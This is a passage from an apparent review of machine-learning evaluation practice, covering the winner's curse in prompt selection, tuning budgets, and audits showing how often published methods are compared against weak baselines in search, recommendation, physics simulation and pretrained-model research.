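$$\theta(B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\big(W^{\text{new}},\,\hat a(B;D)\big)\big],$$

where $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt that a search with budget $B$ returns from development data $D$, and $\mu$ is its expected score on a new question $W^{\text{new}}$. This resembles the curve of Dodge and colleagues, with new data in place of validation data.

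The SIREN reporting method takes the shortlist of prompts that a search has produced and a separate pool of questions. It splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In tests with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, reporting the best prompt's score instead overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method.

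Most of that difference comes from how the reference is defined, not from inflation. The reference assumes that the user picks among the shortlisted prompts at random, with only slightly higher odds for the better ones. With the weights in the main tests, a prompt with 40% accuracy would be picked over one with 30% accuracy 52.5% of the time. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a user who deploys the best prompt should expect to beat it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each reporting rule with its own target on fresh data, the best prompt's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24. So the winner's curse was small in this experiment, where the search had used different questions from the final evaluation.

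The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse and finds that no single correction suits them all. For example, a buyer needs an accurate score for the chosen model, while a benchmark designer may care more about whether the best model ranked first.

### A gain of 41 points over an untuned probe

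Lafrance first saw 41-point gains over an untuned linear probe, but they disappeared when he added XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with 50 tries to choose its settings. This changed the type of classifier as well as the amount of tuning. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, 50 tries alone would produce 41 points only if the standard deviation between settings were 18 points, so the switch to decision trees probably accounted for much of the change.

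A stronger baseline shrank his method's advantage on audio but did not remove all of it. On the 35 datasets that cover different kinds of data, his method performed about as well as the strongest tuned baseline on 30 and led by an average of 12.6 points on the other five. Four of those five used hand-engineered audio features, such as summaries of a sound's frequencies.

Lafrance also reports how his own method did when he chose between its versions by test score. It won or tied on 33 of these 35 datasets, compared with 27 when he chose by validation score, as a user would have to. On 59 ordinary tabular datasets, the figures were 57 and 54.

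### The best embedding for each dataset

Selection can also happen after the experiments have finished. In *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery*, Chen, Ramos and colleagues (2025) compared Morgan fingerprints with embeddings from chemistry models and general language models. The task was to find the best molecule in a collection while testing as few as possible. Each search started with 10 tested molecules and chose 100 more, one at a time. The score is the improvement over the best starting molecule, as a percentage of the largest improvement possible in the collection, averaged over all rounds.

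| Search method | Fingerprint score | Lead of the best embedding on each dataset | Lead of the average embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMAT (the new method) | 74.8 | +9.7 | +2.6 |
| Gaussian process | 72.0 | +6.7 | −3.8 |
| Laplace approximation | 65.3 | +15.9 | +7.0 |

With LLMAT, about three quarters of the embeddings' lead depends on knowing which embedding suits each of the six datasets. With a Gaussian process, which predicts a molecule's value from its similarity to tested molecules, the best embedding beats the fingerprint on five datasets, but the average embedding beats it on only one.

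Neither summary quite matches the result a chemist would get. With only 10 tested molecules, a chemist has hardly any data for choosing an embedding, and so would not get the 9.7-point lead. But the chemist would probably choose a model trained on chemistry rather than pick one at random. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about such a fixed choice, using linear probes trained on each full dataset. Embeddings from T5-Chem, a chemistry model, predicted the property better than fingerprints on four of the six datasets and worse on two. This suggests that a well-chosen embedding has a modest advantage.

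### A whole scan against an outlined tumour

*Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* compared a foundation model with hand-engineered features at predicting whether head and neck cancer would spread to distant organs within two years, using a test set of 508 patients. The foundation model processed whole slices of each scan, while the hand-engineered features described only the area that doctors had outlined as tumour.

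With a small neural network as the classifier, the embeddings had an AUROC of 79.1% and the hand-engineered features 77.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The abstract reports this comparison, but the embeddings' lead disappears with a support vector machine, which raises the hand-engineered features to 79.2% and leaves the embeddings at 79.1%.

Clinical data alone, including age and tumour stage, reached 77.1%, so the images added at most about two points. Unequal inputs could have determined the order of such close scores. Because the image features could make so little difference, the study can't show that either kind of image feature is better.

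The researchers defend the design by saying that training their own comparison network on whole scans would have taken too much computing power, and that the embeddings spare doctors the work of outlining tumours. This is a good argument if a clinic wants to know whether it can skip the outlines. But the design doesn't help explain where a difference in results comes from, because the foundation model's input includes more tissue, while the hand-engineered features benefit from an expert's knowledge of where the tumour is. Running the foundation model on the outlined region as well would separate the two effects. The foundation model also received some information about location, because the researchers used the tumour's position to choose which slices to keep.

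### What an equal budget could mean

Giving both methods the same number of tries is the easiest rule to check. It follows from the best-of-$n$ formula, which gives two methods the same expected gain from selection if they have the same spread of scores and the same number of tries. Readers can also compare the number of tries between papers that used different computers.

However, tries can take very different amounts of compute. In the sentiment example from Dodge and colleagues, one run took 39 seconds for the convolutional network on a graphics processor and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so all 50 tries of logistic regression took as long as two of the network. Giving each method equal compute allows the faster one more tries. This reflects practice, where users are limited by time and hardware rather than by the number of tries. But run time also depends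 on how well the software is written, and seconds on different processors are not strictly comparable.

Neither rule accounts for the search space, the ranges from which the settings come. Suppose that 30% of the configurations in one method's space work well, but only 3% in the other's. Ten random tries find at least one good configuration 97% of the time in the first space and 26% in the second. This is a strong reason to equalize the chance of finding good settings rather than the number of attempts. But nobody knows these percentages beforehand, so researchers can at best fix the ranges in advance, base them on each method's published advice and report them.

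Good tuning ranges come from human effort. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers have had years to learn which settings suit popular models, and that there may be no way to measure how much this helps. Hand-engineered features raise the same problem, because some took decades to design. It is easier to justify counting new effort than old effort. If an expert must outline the tumour on each new patient's scan, that work continues for as long as the method is used, and it is often a bigger burden than computing time.

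Whether to count the cost of pretraining depends on who is deciding, since it is zero for someone who downloads a finished model but may be the largest cost for an organisation that trains a new one. If pretraining costs $P$ and the model will serve $m$ tasks, each task's share is $P/m$, which can be small for a widely used model and very large for one with a single application. Pretraining can also hide some tuning, because developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores on public benchmarks have already done some tuning on those benchmarks, even if later users do none.

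A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative. Dodge and colleagues note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. But which method had the smaller budget can depend on how budget is measured. When DOFA-Large narrowly beat DASHA's adapted network on satellite images, it had fewer tries but used more compute, even excluding its pretraining.

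## How often strong simple baselines are missing: audits of the literature

Examples of badly tuned baselines show that tuning can decide a comparison, but not how often it does. Finding out requires collecting papers by a fixed rule and judging the baselines in each. The main audits of this kind cover learned methods in general, and few of the papers in them involve pretrained models. The audits of search and recommendation cover papers from 1998 to 2018, so their counts mostly describe past practice.

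### Search and recommendation before 2019

Search research is fairly easy to audit because researchers share test collections. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), teams run their systems on the same documents and queries, and the organisers keep the scores. An auditor can compare a later paper's baseline with those scores.

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) audited papers from two conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. A companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, gives the number of papers as 108. Baselines were generally weak and often scored below the median system originally submitted to TREC. Although dozens of papers reported improvements, scores on the standard search task did not rise over the decade. On one collection, the free search system Terrier beat all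 but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, warned that readers can misread the audit's charts, which show results for short queries next to TREC records that teams usually set with longer, more detailed queries. When only short queries are compared, later papers beat the TREC record, and on some collections most of them did. The field had therefore made more progress than the charts suggest, though many papers still used weak baselines.

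Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether a gain over a weak baseline carries over to a strong one. They applied nine methods for making search results more varied to 71 existing sets of rankings. On one of their two measures, facility location analysis significantly improved 42% of the weak sets, 17% of the medium ones and none of the strong ones. A test on only a weak baseline could therefore have shown a real improvement that would not help a good search system.

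In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues searched 11 journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018 for papers with results on one TREC collection, Robust04, and added a few from Google Scholar. Of these, 109 reported average precision, the score they needed. The best baseline in each paper scored below the TREC median in 36 papers (33%), including 8 of the 18 papers on neural methods (44%). With only 18 neural papers, the higher rate could easily be chance. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or other goals, so a low baseline didn't always support a claim of better search.

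The median is a weak baseline. A stronger one is BM25 with query expansion, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. In 65 of the 109 papers (60%), the best result scored below an untuned version of this method. Yang and colleagues used five neural models to reorder the results of a tuned version. Only one model significantly improved them, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315.

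Pretrained language models had only just begun to be used in search at the time of the audit. The audit left out CEDR, a ranking model built on contextual embeddings, because the CEDR paper did not report average precision. CEDR scored 0.538 on nDCG@20, compared with 0.472 for the best model in the audit's tests. The 44% figure is therefore weak evidence about current embedding models.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested whether well-tuned simple methods could beat published neural recommenders. They collected 18 papers from four conferences between 2015 and 2018 that used deep learning to recommend a short list of items, but could run only seven with the original code and data. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes chose, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not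 consistently beat a tuned linear model.

One of the six was CMN, a neural network for recommending products and articles. On one of its three datasets, recommending the same popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for CMN. The paper that introduced CMN did not include this baseline.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended an earlier study to 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Simple or linear methods could outperform 11 of the 12. That rate applies only to papers with usable code and data. The results for the other 14 are unknown, so the share of all 26 could be anywhere from 42% to 96%. Each baseline got 50 tuning attempts, while all but one of the neural methods kept the settings their developers had published. Keeping those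 settings is reasonable because the data and metrics were the same, but it assumes the developers tuned their own methods well.

### Speed claims in physics and engineering

Among large audits, the highest rate of missing strong baselines comes from fluid simulation. The equations of fluid motion usually have no exact solution, so engineers approximate one with numerical solvers. Researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. The solvers are hand-designed algorithms rather than features, but they also compete with a learned model.

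McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the solver. They called a baseline weak if the comparison broke either of two rules:

- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time.
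- The solver must be an efficient one for that equation.

By this standard, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) had a weak baseline, 14 had a strong one and two were doubtful.

Networks and solvers should be compared at equal accuracy because a solver can trade accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid. Comparing a less accurate network with a solver on a fine grid therefore overstates the network's speed advantage. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles, mostly highly cited ones, with stronger baselines. In the most cited article, the network's speed advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times. In seven of the ten, the solver beat the network.

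*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) applies similar rules to software that decides where to place material in a structure, for instance to make it as stiff as possible. Of 57 randomly sampled, openly accessible articles, 28 claimed a speed-up. Language models classified 8 of the 28 (29%) as giving no evidence that the designs were equally good. When Yang and Wang reviewed the articles themselves, they counted 11 (39%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 13% to 49%. Both counts concern only the equal-quality rule, so they are not directly comparable with the 79% for fluids.

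Outside the sample, Yang and Wang checked one claimed speedup step by step. The published timings of OAT, a network that generates designs, imply that it is 134 times faster than classical software on a fine grid. When they ran both on the same computer, the factor was 79. An efficient implementation of the same classical algorithm reduced it to 19. Stopping the classical software once its design was as stiff as OAT's reduced it further, to 3.5. They chose that stopping point after seeing the runs, which gives the classical software its best case. OAT was still faster, so a weak baseline can greatly exaggerate a real advantage.

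The auditors also ran code for six methods from the random sample. Two kept their advantage over the classical method, one kept a smaller advantage, one lost to it, and two could not be compared fairly.

### Building the baseline instead of judging it

Auditors usually need to know a field well to judge its baselines. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build new ones instead. Its 36 prediction tasks come from deep learning papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote a script limited to 30 minutes of running time, with no GPU or pretrained weights.

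They scored each baseline by how much of the published model's advantage over a trivial prediction it recovered:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

Strength is the new baseline's gain over always predicting the most common class, divided by the published model's gain. If always predicting the most common class scores 50, the published model scores 90 and the new baseline scores 86, the strength is 90%. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5%. When each task was scored by the median of up to five attempts, the baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks (33%).

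The baselines were not always simple in the usual sense. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The language model also had access to the published score for most tasks, though not to the test answers. The 33% measures how often one of these baselines was good enough, not how often the original papers lacked a strong baseline. A paper may have reported a strong baseline itself, or contributed something other than accuracy.

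Ellington and colleagues needed public data to rebuild each task, so their sample excludes papers whose data is private. But they chose the tasks without looking at baseline results, so their rate is harder to dismiss as the result of picking known failures.

### What is known about pretrained models

The most direct count for pretrained models is in Chen and colleagues' paper on their EEG-Arena benchmark. For each of 11 earlier benchmarks of EEG foundation models, they report how many deep networks were trained only on the task's labels. Three benchmarks (EEG-FM-Bench, EEG-Bench and OpenEEG-Bench) have none, two have only two each, and the highest number is eight. EEG-Arena has 24, and foundation models still won most of its tasks.

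Their table doesn't count classical decoders, including those that Liu and colleagues ran for each task. A benchmark with no small networks may therefore still include simple methods, as EEG-Bench does. The table shows that small networks are often scarce in EEG benchmarks, but not how often hand-engineered features are missing. It also covers only benchmarks, not the papers that introduce new models.

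For satellite images, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audits 152 papers. The papers share too few benchmarks to compare their models, and the same model gets very different scores on the same benchmark in different papers. Weak baselines are therefore hard to spot, because a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the method or how it was run.

Individual papers on pretrained models have the same gaps that the older audits counted. The original GEARS paper left out the average-response baseline when it tested unseen genes, and papers on DNA models often omit k-mer frequency baselines. But there is no figure for pretrained models comparable to the 79% for fluid simulation.

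### Untuned baselines and baselines in the supplement

A paper can include the right baseline but tune it badly. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared a standard network trained from scratch with eight specialised methods for classifying images with few labelled examples, usually about 50 per class. The study therefore concerns tuning, not hand-engineered features. They tuned every method on each of six datasets, using 100 or 250 configurations, and the baseline beat seven of the eight on average.

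For three of the methods, they could compare their tuned baseline with the one in the original paper:

| Method proposed in the original paper | Accuracy of that paper's baseline | Accuracy of the tuned baseline | Accuracy of the tuned new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks | 46.5% | 58.2% | 54.2% |
| Harmonic networks | 52.2% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Full convolution | 26.4% | 45.0% | 36.6% |

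The tuned baseline scored 6 to 19 points higher than the published baselines, and higher than all three new methods on these datasets. The comparison with published figures is approximate because the training images differ and the new study's small-image test set was slightly harder. But the same differences apply to the new methods, whose scores changed much less after retuning. Deep hybrid networks and harmonic networks came within about 2 points of their published results, and full convolution gained about 5. The original researchers had apparently tuned their own methods much better than their baselines.

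Hand-designed components did not consistently help or hurt. Harmonic networks, which combine preset filters with learned weights, were the only method to beat the tuned baseline on average, by 68.7% to 67.9%. Deep hybrid networks, which start with a fixed transformation of the image, averaged only 60.3%.

Researchers can also run a strong baseline properly but report it where few readers will look. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar et al., 2018) used deep networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Its main results compare the networks with simpler clinical scores. The supplement reports a logistic regression with much richer input, which comes much closer to the networks. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles on fluid simulation that compared against a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the results or appendix.

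### Why weak baselines persist

Researchers who propose a new method have a strong incentive to tune it and little incentive to tune its competitor. This can bias comparisons even when no one intends to mislead, because researchers tend to keep working on the new method until it wins and then write the paper. McGreivy and Hakim add that careers in scientific machine learning depend on the belief that the field will be useful, which discourages researchers from publishing negative results.

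Selective reporting can be seen in paper abstracts. Physics-informed neural networks are a popular way to solve equations, but experts know that they are much slower than standard solvers on ordinary simulation problems. In a random sample of 60 papers on these networks, only 5 (8%) compared their speed or cost with that of standard solvers in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 (80%) made the comparison in the abstract. Some of the 60 papers may have left it out because the result was already well known or because speed wasn't their aim. Still, a reader who relied on abstracts would see almost only favorable comparisons.

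In a registered report, a journal accepts a study before the researchers collect the data, so publication doesn't depend on the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

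Strong baselines are also missing for practical reasons. Choosing an efficient solver takes expertise that machine-learning researchers often lack, and even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation. In research on recommender systems, tuning could take days or weeks even on small datasets, and researchers often did not share the code for their baselines.

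Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several papers used an earlier neural method, NCF, as a state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model beat it on another. Lin (2018) describes a partial remedy from language processing, where researchers copy the table of earlier results into each new paper and add their own. This makes it harder to choose only weak baselines, but it also preserves the score of any baseline that was run badly in the first paper.

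Reviewers have less and less time to catch such problems. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to Ellington and colleagues. AI systems now write papers too, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that many of these papers compare mainly with older or easier baselines. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor compared against it.

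### How far the rates can be trusted

Researchers tend to audit fields they already suspect. Yang and colleagues set out to test Lin's criticism of neural search, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cited earlier signs of problems in recommendation research. The rates they found may be accurate for those fields, but probably overstate how common weak baselines are elsewhere. The two 2026 studies with less targeted samples each found a lower rate, about a third, though they measured different things.

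The rates also depend on what counts as a strong baseline. In the search audit, a third of the baselines fell short of the TREC median. More would presumably have fallen short of BM25 with query expansion, since 60% of the papers' best results did. McGreivy and Hakim judged the articles by their own rules, and other specialists might have disagreed about which solvers were efficient. The gap between 8 and 11 articles in the topology audit shows how much the count can depend on who applies the rule, even when the rule is fixed.

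Audits may also suffer from publication bias. A paper showing that a simple old method beats a famous network is surprising and easy to remember, while one that finds adequate baselines is hard to publish. An auditor also has an incentive to tune the simple method more carefully than the network, which is the original problem in reverse. A mistake in running someone else's network can make it look much worse than it is, as with GraphFP in the molecular benchmark.

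Repeating audits doesn't help much if they all use the same datasets and methods. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 51 papers from a conference's reproducibility track and found that they relied on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and evaluation methods. Registered reports could reduce publication bias, since a journal would publish an audit even if it found the baselines adequate.
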